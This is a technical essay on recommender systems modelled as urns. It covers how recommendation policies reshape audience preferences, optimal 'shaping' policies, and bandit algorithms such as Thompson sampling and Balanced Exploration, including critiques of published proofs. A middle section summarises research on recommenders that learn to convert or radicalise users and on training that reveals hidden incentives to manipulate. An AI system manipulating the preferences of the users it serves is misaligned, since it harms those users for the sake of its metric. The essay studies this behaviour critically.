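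Between these extremes, the effect of early luck fades, but it can fade more slowly than ordinary sampling noise. Suppose an urn has, by chance, one type-1 ball in place of a type-2 ball. On average, a type-1 visitor adds 1 − d1 type-1 balls and a type-2 visitor adds d2. Whenever a visit draws the changed ball, the expected number of new type-1 balls is higher by 1 − d1 − d2. This number is the second eigenvalue of the matrix of expected additions (the largest is 1), and it measures how strongly a surplus reproduces itself.

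As the urn grows to N balls, an early surplus grows in proportion to N^(1 − d1 − d2), while the sampling noise in N independent votes grows like √N. The surplus grows faster than the noise when the second eigenvalue, 1 − d1 − d2, is above 1/2, or equivalently when d1 + d2 is below 1/2.

David Freedman found this threshold in 1965 for urns that treat both colours alike, as Pemantle recounts. Modelling the audio service requires a more general result, because its two types have different like rates and the colour of each new ball depends on a random reaction. *Functional limit theorems for multitype branching processes and generalized Pólya urns* (Janson, 2003) covers urns of this kind. The method treats the balls as a population whose members reproduce independently at random times, so an extra ball at the start can leave many more descendants than one that arrives late.

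When d1 + d2 is above the threshold, the deviations of single runs from the average eventually follow a bell curve, whatever the starting mix. Janson explains that when d1 + d2 is below the threshold, the first draws account for most of the variance, and the deviations have no simple distribution.

Two copies of a service might, by luck, have type-1 shares of 45% and 55% when each urn holds 100 balls. If d1 + d2 is 0.5, the expected difference falls from 10 percentage points to 1 point at 10,000 balls and 0.1 points at a million. If d1 + d2 is 0.25, the difference is still about 3 points at 10,000 balls and 1 point at a million. For comparison, sampling noise in a million independent votes with a share near 80% would be only about 0.04 points.

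The audio service is exactly on the boundary, since its switching rates of 0.1 and 0.4 add up to 0.5. Janson finds that in this case the variance of the number of type-1 balls grows like n log n after n draws, slightly faster than for independent votes. Each tenfold growth of the urn contributes roughly the same amount to the variance, so the 900 visits that take the urn from 100 to 1,000 balls cause about as much of the eventual uncertainty as the next 9,000.

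Under the personalising policy, d1 + d2 is the sum of the two dislike rates for the favourites, so it is below 1/2 whenever those rates average less than 25%. In the decreasing-influence model, then, chance outcomes among the first visitors affect the makeup of the audience for longer when the service pleases its users more.

### Why the constant-influence population keeps moving

Under constant influence, the steps never shrink, so the sum of their squares is infinite and the argument that single runs converge fails. The expected share approaches 80%, but the share in a single run keeps fluctuating around that value.

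We can find the size of these movements by looking at one ball at a time. Each visit draws a ball at random, and the reaction may recolour a ball of that type. Only the totals matter, so we can assume that the drawn ball is the one that changes. Each ball then switches back and forth at rates d1 and d2, whatever colour the others have. In the long run, each ball has an 80% chance of being type 1, independently of the rest. The number of type-1 balls therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N0 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

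Physicists call this arrangement the Ehrenfest urn, in which balls hop between two containers. *The pseudo-quantum representation of finite reversible Markov chains* (2026) proves that the urn splits into independent balls when the two switching rates are equal and each ball moves at its own random times. The audio service has unequal rates. *Game Dynamics and Equilibrium Computation in the Population Protocol Model* (Alistarh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) derives the long-run distribution for urns with unequal rates, as part of a study of agents that adjust their strategies in repeated games.

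For 100 balls, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 balls, so the type-1 share is about 80% plus or minus 4 percentage points. The share lies between 76% and 84% about three quarters of the time, and between 72% and 88% about 97% of the time. The standard deviation is about 13 points for an urn of ten balls and 0.4 points for an urn of 10,000.

In the variant that recolours balls only with probability β, both switching rates are lower by the same factor, so the long-run share and the size of the fluctuations stay the same. In a ten-ball urn, for example, the standard deviation is still about 13 percentage points, however small β is.

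After 1,000 visits from an even start with 100 balls, podcast fans make up about 71% of the growing urn, plus or minus 2 points. That is well below their long-run share, but the fluctuations continue to shrink. The fixed urn is already close to its long-run share of 80%, and its fluctuations will stay at 4 points however long the service runs. On average, half of any departure from 80% disappears after about 140 visits, but new departures keep arising. An operator whose service behaves like the fixed urn could see podcast fans fall from 84% of the audience to 76% within a few hundred visits, even though the policy and the like rates had not changed.

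## Choosing recommendations that move the population

Suppose a podcast producer buys the audio service and wants as many podcast fans in its audience as possible. The producer can't change the four like rates, but it can choose the policy (p, q), which affects the two switching rates. Nadkarni and colleagues show that finding the shaping policy, the one that produces the largest type-1 share, takes only two sums.

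### One comparison for each type of user

Every visit ends in a vote for type 1 or type 2, and the producer wants votes for type 1. When a podcast fan arrives, recommending a podcast produces a type 1 vote with probability b11, the chance that the fan likes it. Recommending music produces one with probability 1 − b12, the chance that the fan dislikes it. The podcast is the better choice when b11 > 1 − b12, which is the same as b11 + b12 > 1.

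For a music fan, a podcast produces a vote for type 1 with probability b21, and music does so with probability 1 − b22. Music is the better choice when b21 + b22 is below 1. Theorem 1 of *Influencing Bandits* states the resulting policy:

- Show arm 1 to type-1 users if b11 + b12 > 1, and arm 2 otherwise.
- Show arm 2 to type-2 users if b21 + b22 < 1, and arm 1 otherwise.

A sum above 1 means that users of that type like the two arms more than half the time on average. Both conditions therefore amount to showing the promoted arm to a type that is easy to please in this sense, and the rival arm to a type that is hard to please. Users who are easy to please mostly give likes, while the others mostly give dislikes.

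With the audio service's original rates of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the sums are 1.3 for podcast fans and 0.8 for music fans. A producer trying to create podcast fans should therefore recommend podcasts to podcast fans and music to music fans. A service that only wanted to please its users would follow the same personalising policy, so an outsider could not tell the two apart from their recommendations.

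The producer and a personalising service would make different recommendations if music fans liked podcasts 50% of the time instead of 20%. Music fans would still prefer music, so the personalising service would keep showing it to them. But their sum would now be 1.1, so the producer would switch them to podcasts.

### Why the best next step is also the best long-run plan

Theorem 1 covers only the next visit. In many problems, taking the largest immediate gain leads to a poor result later, so a producer might wonder whether to win music fans over gradually instead.

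The formula for the long-run share, d2/(d1 + d2), shows why this worry doesn't apply to two types. The share rises when d2 rises and falls when d1 rises. The policy for podcast fans affects only d1, and the policy for music fans affects only d2, so the producer can deal with each separately:

d1 = b12 − p(b11 + b12 − 1)

d2 = b21 + q(1 − b21 − b22)

Setting p to 1 minimizes d1 if b11 + b12 is above 1, and setting q to 1 maximizes d2 if b21 + b22 is below 1. These are the same conditions as before, and by Theorem 2, the policy with the best next step also has the highest long-run share.

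The proof by Nadkarni and colleagues compares only policies that keep p and q fixed, but the result can be extended to policies that change over time or respond to the audience. At the last visit, the choice in Theorem 1 is best whatever the mix of users, because z appears in neither condition. Under that choice, the expected final share is a linear function of the share before the visit, and its slope is never negative if the urn holds at least two balls. At the second-to-last visit, the service should therefore aim for the highest expected share, which again means following Theorem 1. The same reasoning applies to each earlier visit, for both kinds of urn.

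A service can thus follow the shaping policy without knowing the current audience, its history or the time remaining. It does need to know the like rates, or at least whether each sum is above or below 1, and a new service would have to learn this while the population is already shifting.

### Four ways to enlarge the same group

Two yes-or-no conditions give four possible shaping policies. The policy (1, 1), which gives everyone their favourite, applies when type-1 users are easy to please and type-2 users are hard to please. If both types are easy to please, the policy is (1, 0), which is ordinary promotion and shows arm 1 to everyone.

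If both types of user are hard to please, the policy is (0, 1), which shows everyone arm 2, the rival of the arm that the producer wants to promote. For example, suppose the producer wants to promote podcasts over music, and the like rates are 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Podcast fans like podcasts 70% of the time and reject music 90% of the time, while music fans like podcasts 30% of the time and reject music 50% of the time. Because rejecting music counts as a vote for podcasts, showing music to either type produces more votes for podcasts than showing podcasts does, so the producer would recommend only music.

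The policy (0, 0) gives everyone the arm they like less. It applies when type-1 users are hard to please and type-2 users are easy to please. Podcast fans see music and reject it, while music fans see podcasts and often like them.

Nadkarni and colleagues simulate one set of like rates for each policy, and another set in which the two types mirror each other. The table compares the long-run results of the shaping and personalising policies. The first four shares under shaping come from their paper, and the other figures are calculated from the model.

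| Like rates | Shaping policy | Type-1 share, shaping | Type-1 share, personalising | Likes per 100 recommendations, shaping | Likes per 100 recommendations, personalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 | (1, 1): favourites | 80% | 80% | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | (1, 0): arm 1 for all | 86% | 75% | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | (0, 1): arm 2 for all | 83% | 62.5% | 16.7 | 62.5 |
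| 0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | (0, 0): the less favoured arm | 86% | 57% | 17.1 | 65.7 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | (1, 0): arm 1 for all | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5 | 90.0 |

When everyone sees arm 1, every like is a vote for type 1 and every dislike is a vote for type 2. In the long run, the type-1 share equals the fraction of votes for type 1, so it also equals the like rate. When everyone sees arm 2, the long-run like rate equals the type-2 share. A producer who shows only music to promote podcasts therefore gets fewer likes as more users come to prefer podcasts.

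### What shaping costs in likes

With like rates of 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, shaping raises the type-1 share from 57% to 86% but lowers likes from about 66 to 17 per 100 recommendations. If the audience starts evenly split, the like rate is 35% on the first day instead of 65%. It then keeps falling as podcast fans who are offered music make up more of the audience. Users would notice the drop, as would any operator that records likes.

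In the urn model, these users keep arriving even if the service keeps showing them things they dislike. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that such users may come to dislike the recommender too. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) analyses a system whose users can leave. When a user's type is known, the best policy is always to show that type's favourite arm. A user who likes that arm with probability P then gives P/(1 − P) likes on average before leaving. With the rates above, a type-1 user would give about 2.3 likes under this policy, compared with about 0.1 if always shown the other arm.

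Promotion through rejection also depends strongly on how much a dislike counts. In the five-ball variant of the growing urn, a like adds five balls of the shown arm's colour, while a dislike adds three of the rival's colour and two of the shown arm's. This lowers the threshold for each sum from 1 to 1/3. Every sum in the table is above 1/3, so the shaping policy would be to show arm 1 to everyone in all five cases. The same is true if dislikes have no effect. The perverse-looking policies (0, 1) and (0, 0) are therefore best understood as consequences of the model's most questionable assumption, that a dislike counts as a full vote for the rival.

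A recommendation that users reject can still help a recommender if it strengthens their existing preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated users who become more partisan when they see posts from the opposing side. The recommender learned to show those posts first and collect clicks on posts from the users' own side later.

Shaping is much harder to notice when users like almost everything. Suppose type-1 users like podcasts 90% of the time and the other content 70% of the time, and type-2 users do the reverse. Personalising then keeps an evenly split audience evenly split. Showing podcasts to everyone raises the type-1 share from 50% to 87.5%, while the long-run like rate falls only from 90% to 87.5%.

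Most of the loss in likes comes early. At the even split, showing podcasts to everyone gets 80 likes per 100 recommendations instead of 90. In a growing urn that starts with 100 balls, the expected share of podcast fans reaches 82% after 1,000 visits, and the like rate recovers to 86%. An operator who watched only the overall like rate would see a dip and then a steady improvement, but the improvement comes from the growing share of podcast fans. The remaining music fans still like only 70% of what they see, instead of 90%. Separate like rates for each type would show this, but it affects the overall rate less and less as the share of music fans shrinks.

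### When a system that counts only likes will convert users

So far the producer has had its own reason to want podcast fans. With like rates of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, a service that only tries to maximize likes also has a reason to create podcast fans.

Under the personalising policy, podcast fans make up 75% of the long-run audience, and the like rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.850. If everyone sees podcasts, podcast fans make up 6/7 of the audience, and the like rate is 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.6 = 0.857. A system that maximises long-run likes would therefore show music fans podcasts, even though they prefer music. A system that maximises only the next like would instead show each user their favourite, because that is always what they are most likely to like.

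The gain comes from a trade that we can follow for a single recommendation under constant influence:

1. Showing a music fan a podcast instead of music lowers the chance of a like from 70% to 60%, at a cost of 0.1 likes.
2. It raises the chance that a type-2 ball becomes a type-1 ball from 30% to 60%.
3. A converted ball brings 0.2 more likes the next time a visit draws it, because podcast fans like their favourite 90% of the time and music fans 70%.
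4. The advantage fades, since either kind of ball may change colour later. Under the personalising policy it shrinks by a factor of 0.6 with each draw, so it adds up to 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5 likes.

The recommendation thus costs 0.1 likes now and brings in 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 likes later. In general, starting from the personalising policy, showing arm 1 to type-2 users raises long-run likes when

(b21 + b22 − 1)(b11 − b22)/(2 − b11 − b22) > b22 − b21.

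The right-hand side is the immediate loss of likes. The first factor on the left is the extra chance of conversion, and the rest is the value of a converted ball. If type 1 is no easier to please than type 2, conversion brings no benefit, so a like-maximising service would not try to convert the mirror-image population. In the original audio service, podcasts convert fewer music fans than music does, so showing them podcasts would lose likes now and later.

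The incentive in the example also depends on the exact like rates. If music fans liked podcasts 55% of the time instead of 60%, showing everyone podcasts would still raise the type-1 share from 75% to about 85%, but the like rate would be 84.6%, slightly below the personalising policy's 85%. The two policies break even when music fans like podcasts about 57% of the time. A system that maximises long-run likes converts users only when doing so loses few likes in the short run and makes those users noticeably easier to please afterwards.

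On real platforms, some users are plausibly easier to please than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two possible reasons. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones.

The incentive is even stronger in the model of Shah and colleagues, where dislikes have no effect and users like only the arms they favour. The paper's benchmark policy always shows the arm with the highest like rate, and eventually everyone in the audience favours that arm. With an ordinary urn, this policy earns fewer total likes over T visits than it would if everyone had favoured that arm from the start. The gap grows only like log T, so the average loss per visit from converting the audience approaches zero.

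### How far ahead the system looks

The benefit of converting users takes time to appear. With the rates 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and an even starting split, showing everyone podcasts gets 75 likes per 100 recommendations at first, while personalising gets 80. The next table gives the approximate number of visits the podcast-only policy needs to catch up, for urns that start with 100 balls.

| | Decreasing influence | Constant influence |
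|---|---|---|
| Like rate catches up | 450 visits | 170 visits |
| Total likes catch up | 1,500 visits | 540 visits |

These numbers are calculated from the model and also scale with the starting size of the urn. With 10,000 balls, the podcast-only policy would need about 150,000 visits under decreasing influence to exceed personalising in total reward. A live test that ended earlier would favour personalising, so short tests give some protection against conversion, even when that isn't their purpose.

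The point also holds beyond the urn model. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that can change how a person will judge the systems' later actions. In one simple setting, a person starts with one set of preferences and the system can permanently switch them to another. They prove that if the best average reward after the switch is higher than any the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the planning horizon is long enough. In one of their examples, showing a user conspiracy theories earns −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, so the total reward is positive from the third step.

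Their theorem does not apply directly to the urn, where conversion is uncertain and reversible, but the comparison between 0.857 and 0.850 has the same form. The proof does not establish how long the horizon must be, which in the urn depends on how much history the platform already has.

A short horizon doesn't remove every harmful incentive. Carroll and colleagues also describe a system that can offer clickbait, which gets more engagement now but erodes the user's trust. A system that counts only the next reaction always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because lost trust reduces later engagement. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The two-type urn can't represent this loss of trust because each type's like rates stay the same regardless of what the service has shown.

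It can also be hard to keep a system short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that is present, meaning some behaviour would improve performance, and one that is revealed, meaning the algorithm would learn to act on it. In the podcast example, the incentive to convert music fans is present for any service judged by its total likes, but it stays hidden if the algorithm learns only from the next like.

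Krueger and colleagues tested whether such an incentive stays hidden, using a small game in which one action always earns more now but reduces the next reward. They trained agents to value only the immediate reward, and with ordinary learning the agents behaved short-sightedly, as intended. They then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of the resulting agents gave up immediate reward for later reward, although each agent's goal had not changed. A platform that trains its recommenders on the next click, but keeps whichever version has the best figures over several months, might select for conversion in a similar way.

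It is less clear how many real recommenders optimise long-term reward. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, the usual method for doing this, as still largely experimental in recommendation and not widely deployed. But some companies have tested it on a very large scale. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. A policy trained on the reward from a whole session increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% compared with a policy that optimised only one step ahead. A session is probably too short for a policy to gain much by converting users, so the increase is weak evidence that tastes changed.

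*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system with a longer horizon, which estimates the value of the continuing relationship between a viewer and a creator. The system raised revenue by 38.64% in a test on the live-streaming feed of the video app Kwai, with more than 20 million users in the treatment group. On the short-video feed of Kwai's sister app Kuaishou, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper calls even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant at that scale. As with Spotify's podcast figures, either better matching or changed tastes could produce such gains.

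In the podcast example, converting users raises likes by 0.8% in relative terms. Likes and watch time are different measures, but platforms that value improvements of a tenth of a percent would have good commercial reason to keep such a policy.

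## Learning the like rates while the population moves

To follow the shaping policy, a new service has to learn from its users' reactions whether each type's two like rates add up to more than 1. Under decreasing influence it has to learn quickly, because the first votes move the population most.

If the service can observe users' types, the changing audience does not distort what it learns. A podcast fan's reaction to a podcast is evidence about b11 whether podcast fans make up 20% or 80% of the audience. The mix affects only how fast the service collects evidence about each type. If music fans become rare, the service learns about them slowly, but it also has fewer chances to show them the wrong arm.

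### Counting mistakes in lost votes

Nadkarni and colleagues define their own version of regret, which counts votes instead of likes. At each visit, it is the expected number of votes for type 1 that the service loses by using its own policy instead of the shaping policy on the same population. Showing the wrong arm loses Δ1 = |b11 + b12 − 1| votes if the user is type 1 and Δ2 = |b21 + b22 − 1| if the user is type 2. In the audio service, Δ1 is 0.3 and Δ2 is 0.2, so choosing by coin toss for an evenly split audience loses an average of 0.125 votes per visit. Cumulative regret is the sum over all visits.

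Each comparison starts from the same population, so this regret leaves out the later effects of a lost vote. A missing type-1 ball makes a type-1 visitor less likely at every later visit. An appendix to the paper compares the regret with the true shortfall of type-1 balls. The shortfall is larger whenever d1 + d2 is below 1 under the shaping policy, as it is for all five sets of like rates in the paper's simulations of two arms with unknown rates.

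### Explore first, then commit

The simpler of the paper's two learning algorithms is explore-then-commit:

1. For the first m visits, the service picks an arm by coin toss and records the reaction under the user's type and the arm.
2. It divides likes by showings to estimate the four like rates.
3. It adds up the two estimates for each type and applies the shaping rule to the sums.
4. It keeps the resulting policy for the remaining T − m visits, whatever the later reactions are.

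Nadkarni and colleagues could bound the regret only for symmetric like rates, where b11 = b22 and b12 = b21, so that both gaps equal the same number Δ. Their Theorem 3 limits the regret to

mΔ/2 + (T − m)Δe^(−mΔ²/8).

The first term is the regret from choosing arms by coin toss, which gives the wrong arm half the time. The second is the regret from committing to the wrong arm, multiplied by a bound on the probability of doing so. More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second, and the paper balances them by setting m = 8 ln(T)/Δ².

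With like rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 and 1,000 visits, Δ is 0.6 and m is about 154. Exploration loses about 46 votes, and the second term adds about 0.5. The paper describes this second term as shrinking like 1/T, but it equals (1 − m/T)Δ, which approaches the constant 0.6 as T grows. The error is harmless because adding a constant doesn't change logarithmic growth. The chosen m also doesn't minimize the bound, since about 98 exploratory visits would reduce the total to 36 votes.

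The proof contains two further slips. It assumes m/2 observations for each like rate, as if all visitors belonged to one type, but the m visits are split among four like rates, so each has about m/4. It also uses four times the maximum variance of a like-or-dislike reaction. The overstated variance more than makes up for the overstated number of observations as long as each type accounts for at least about a quarter of the exploratory visits.

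A bigger practical problem is that the formula for m contains the gap Δ, which the service doesn't know before it explores. A service that allowed for a gap as small as 0.3 would explore for 614 of its 1,000 visits, and would lose about 184 votes if the true gap were 0.6.

How much those lost votes matter depends on the type of urn. Suppose the service starts from 50 balls of each colour, explores for 154 visits, and then commits correctly. Its regret is 46 votes under both decreasing and constant influence. Under decreasing influence, the expected type-1 share after 1,000 visits is about 76%, compared with 82% for a service given the like rates from the start. Under constant influence, both services reach about 87.5%, and exploration lowers the share by only 0.03 percentage points.

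The difference comes from how long the effect of a lost vote lasts. In the growing urn, a vote lost at the first visit lowers the final share by about 0.15 points, and one lost at the last visit lowers it by 0.09. In the fixed urn, the first lost vote has almost no effect by the end, while the last one lowers the final share by one point. Nadkarni and colleagues show that the same regret bounds hold in both models, although the loss in final share differs.

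### Thompson sampling

Explore-then-commit does all its guessing at the start, when votes in a growing urn matter most, and never corrects a wrong choice. Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, mixes exploration with exploitation throughout. The service keeps a probability distribution for each like rate and narrows it as reactions come in. For a like rate with a likes and c dislikes so far, it uses the Beta(a + 1, c + 1) distribution, which is flat between 0 and 1 before the first reaction and later forms an ever narrower peak around the observed rate. Each visit has four steps:

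1. The service sees the user's type.
2. It draws one random value from the distribution of each like rate for that type.
3. It applies the shaping rule to the sum of the two drawn values.
4. It shows the chosen arm and adds the reaction to that arm's count of likes or dislikes.

Suppose podcast fans have given podcasts three likes and one dislike, and music one like and two dislikes. If the service draws 0.70 for podcasts and 0.45 for music, the sum is 1.15 and it shows a podcast. If it draws 0.55 and 0.30, the sum is 0.85 and it shows music. With so little data, both results are common. After ten showings of each arm with typical reactions, fewer than one draw in ten would lead to the wrong choice, and after a hundred showings of each, almost none would. Exploration therefore fades without anyone choosing m, T or Δ in advance.

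*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes standard Thompson sampling, which also draws one value for each arm but plays the arm with the higher value. For a podcast fan, the shaping version shows a podcast when the value drawn for b11 is above 1 minus the value drawn for b12. Subtracting a Beta draw from 1 swaps the roles of likes and dislikes, so the shaping version is standard Thompson sampling with success defined as a vote for type 1, meaning a like for podcasts or a dislike for music.

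Nadkarni and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with explore-then-commit under decreasing influence, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 visits each. Thompson sampling did clearly better on both type-1 share and regret for every set of like rates they present. For the four asymmetric sets, it did better even though they had tried every possible exploration length m for explore-then-commit and picked the one with the highest final share. A real service could not choose m with this hindsight. The paper gives the results as curves, for only these few sets of like rates.

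### Testing the proof for Thompson sampling

Theorem 4 of the paper states that the regret of Thompson sampling grows at most like log T for any like rates. The log T growth rate is correct if neither gap is zero, but the printed proof does not establish it.

The service shows a podcast fan the wrong arm only if the sum of the two drawn values differs from the true sum by at least Δ1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of this is at most the variance of the sum divided by Δ1². This variance is at most about a quarter of 1/n1 + 1/n2, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of times podcast fans have seen each arm. The proof treats f1, the fraction of podcast fans' visits at which the service shows arm 1, as a constant strictly between 0 and 1. Both n1 and n2 then grow in proportion to t, so the chance of an error falls like 1/t and the errors add up to log T.

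But a constant fraction strictly between 0 and 1 would mean that the service makes mistakes at a steady rate forever. Suppose that both types in the audio service see the right arm on 90% of their visits. The service then loses about 27,000 votes to mistakes in a million visits, whereas Theorem 4, with 90% inserted for f1 and its type-2 counterpart f2, limits the regret to about 205 votes. If the algorithm learns properly, f1 approaches 0 or 1 instead, and the factor 1/(f1(1 − f1)) in the bound grows without limit.

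The proof has two smaller gaps. It applies Chebyshev's inequality around the true like rates, although the draws are centred on the service's estimates. It also assumes that the type-2 share never exceeds the long-run type-1 share, which is false if the audio service starts with 90% music fans.

We can find the regret bound that Chebyshev's inequality gives by counting errors. Let k be the number of times podcast fans have seen the wrong arm. Most of the uncertainty concerns that arm, so the chance of another error is at most about 1/(4Δ1²k). If k grows at this rate, then after n visits by podcast fans it reaches √(n/2)/Δ1, and the number of lost votes reaches √(n/2). The argument therefore yields regret of order √T. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves a guarantee of nearly the same order, √(NT ln T), for ordinary bandits with N arms, however small the gap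 is.

Chebyshev's inequality is too weak here because it uses only the variance. The chance that a narrow Beta distribution produces a draw far from its centre falls exponentially with the number of observations. If the chance of an error after k errors is about e^(−ckΔ²) for some constant c, then k grows only like ln(n)/(cΔ²), and the regret like ln(n)/(cΔ). This correction is heuristic because it assumes the estimates are close to the truth. The service's own choices determine which data it collects, so an unlucky start could leave the better arm neglected.

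Agrawal and Goyal (2011) closed this gap before the paper appeared. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, they proved that with two arms the expected regret is of order ln(T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. Each user type in the shaping problem is a two-armed bandit of this kind, with success rates b11 and 1 − b12 for podcast fans and b21 and 1 − b22 for music fans. The changing population determines when each type arrives but not how its members react, and neither type can arrive more than T times, so adding the two bounds gives regret of order log T. The rate in Theorem 4 therefore holds, but its constant does not, because that constant contains f1 and f2.

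The term 1/Δ³ is large when a type's like rates add up to nearly 1. With a gap of 0.05 it is 8,000, which is too large to be informative about a run of 1,000 visits. Mistakes also matter little when the gap is this small, since 1,000 of them would lose only 50 votes.

For larger gaps, *Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a sharper result. It proves that for rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm's regret eventually grows as slowly as any sensible algorithm's can, a limit that Lai and Robbins established in 1985. For the like rates 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, that limit is about 1.3 ln T, or 9 votes in 1,000 visits. The limit describes very long runs, so 9 is a rough guide for 1,000 visits, but it is far below the 46 votes that explore-then-commit loses in its exploration phase alone.

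### When the service cannot see types

If types are invisible, the service must use the same policy for everyone, and the better arm can depend on the mix of users. Showing a podcast instead of music changes the expected votes for type 1 by

z(b11 + b12 − 1) + (1 − z)(b21 + b22 − 1).

If both sums are above 1, or both are below 1, the same arm is better for both types, so the service loses nothing by not seeing users' types. In the original audio service, the sums are 1.3 and 0.8, and the expression becomes 0.5z − 0.2. Podcasts therefore win more votes when podcast fans make up more than 40% of the audience, and music wins more below that share. Even a service that knew all four like rates could reach only about 67% podcast fans in the long run by showing everyone podcasts, compared with 80% if it could also see types.

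Learning also becomes harder, because a dislike can mean either that the arm is poor or that the wrong user saw it. Shah and colleagues study this problem for a platform that aims to collect likes from users who like only the arms they favour. In their model, the exponent α sets how strongly likes attract similar users, and α = 1 gives the ordinary urn.

They first test the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), a standard method for ordinary bandits. At each visit, UCB shows the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's observed like rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, √(γ ln(t)/n). Here t is the number of visits so far, n is the number of times UCB has shown the arm, and γ is a constant. The bonus guarantees that UCB eventually returns to a neglected arm.

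In a population that reacts to likes, UCB can return to the best arm too late. Suppose the best arm has been shown k times, each time to a user who favours another arm. Its score is then only the bonus, √(γ ln(t)/k), and UCB shows it again only when this exceeds the rival's observed like rate. Since ln t must grow in proportion to k, the wait before the next attempt grows exponentially with the number of failures. During the wait, the rival collects likes, which bring in more users who favour it. The chance that the next attempt reaches a user who favours the best arm therefore shrinks exponentially with k, so there is a positive probability that no attempt succeeds, even if there are infinitely many. In those runs UCB shows the worse arm almost all the time, so its average regret grows in proportion to T.

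More exploration does not solve the problem if the service explores at random. A second algorithm shows random arms for a fixed period and then commits to the arm with the most likes. When α = 1, the arm that gets the first likes attracts users who will like it again. The probability that the best arm gets no likes during exploration falls only as a power of the length of that period. Exploring for longer makes this less likely but adds regret, and even the best choice of length gives regret of at least order T^c, where c = μb/(μb + θμa). Here μa and μb are the like rates of the best and second-best arms among users who favour them, and θ is the best arm's starting score. With like rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and a starting score of 1, c is 0.375. With a starting score of 10, c is about 0.06, because an arm with that much initial popularity is unlikely to get no likes.

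If α is above 1, the best arm can stop getting likes altogether after a finite number, and random exploration has linear regret too.

### Keeping the audience balanced while exploring

Shah and colleagues designed an algorithm called Balanced Exploration for this problem. At every exploratory visit, it shows the arm with the fewest likes so far, which gives an arm that got few likes early on by chance more opportunities to catch up. Exploration ends when every arm has at least n likes, where n is ln T multiplied by a factor that can grow very slowly with T. The algorithm then commits to the arm that reached n likes in the fewest showings.

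The rule works because it keeps the arms' likes almost equal. If the arms also start with equal scores, about equal numbers of users favour each one, so the number of showings is a fair measure of quality.

In the paper's simulations of 30,000 visits with like rates of 0.5 and 0.3, ln T is about 10 and the factor is about 4.7, so each arm needs about 49 likes under the rule. Half the users favour each arm, so users like the better arm in 25% of its showings and the other in 15%. The better arm should reach 49 likes after about 196 showings and the other after about 327. Exploration therefore takes less than 2% of the run.

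Some regret is unavoidable even with perfect balance. To be sure which arm is best, an algorithm must let the inferior arm collect about ln T likes, and these likes attract users who favour it. After the algorithm commits, the chance that visitor t is one of those users is roughly ln(T)/t when α = 1. These chances add up to a regret of about (ln T)², compared with about ln T in an ordinary bandit. Shah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of growth across all like rates.

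The table shows how regret grows with the number of visits T for different strengths of reinforcement, leaving out constant factors.

| | No reinforcement (α = 0) | Weak (α between 0 and 1) | Ordinary urn (α = 1) | Strong (α above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | ln T | T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α | (ln T)² | (ln T)^α |
| UCB | ln T | T | T | T |
| Random exploration, then commitment | ln T | At least T^(1−α) × (ln T)^(α/(1−α)) | At least T^c | T |
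| Balanced Exploration | Nearly the best possible | Nearly the best possible | Nearly the best possible | Nearly the best possible |

For a million visits, the formulas put the best possible regret at about 3,700 when α is 0.5, 190 when α is 1 and 51 when α is 1.5. Strong reinforcement locks in a careless algorithm's mistakes, but it can help a careful one, because the audience follows quickly once the algorithm promotes the right arm. With weak reinforcement, users who favour the rejected arm keep arriving for a long time.

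A variant of Balanced Exploration drops arms as soon as the evidence against them is strong enough. Its regret has exactly the best possible order, but it needs to know α and the starting scores. In the simulations, it could do badly if the setting for how cautiously it dropped arms was poorly chosen, and plain Balanced Exploration was more reliable. Random exploration for √T visits did about as badly as UCB at α = 1, although linear regret has been proved only for UCB.

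### Dropping arms after too many dislikes

Balanced Exploration is slow when an arm is unpopular, because it has to keep showing the arm until it gets enough likes. Deshpande and colleagues propose counting dislikes instead. Their restaurant recommender has access to each diner's type. For each type, it picks at random among the remaining restaurants and drops a restaurant once diners of that type have given it more than 3 ln T dislikes.

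In the simulations, which run for 5,000 visits, this means dropping a restaurant at its 26th dislike. One set of simulations uses like rates for the two restaurants of 0.8 and 0.4 among type-1 diners and 0.2 and 0.7 among type-2 diners. With these rates, the recommender should drop the worse restaurant after about 43 showings to type-1 diners and 33 to type-2 diners. A version of Balanced Exploration that requires 26 likes from each type for each restaurant would need to show the worse restaurant about 65 times to type-1 diners and 130 times to type-2 diners. Multiplying by the likes lost at each showing gives a total loss of about 34 likes for counting dislikes and 91 for counting likes.

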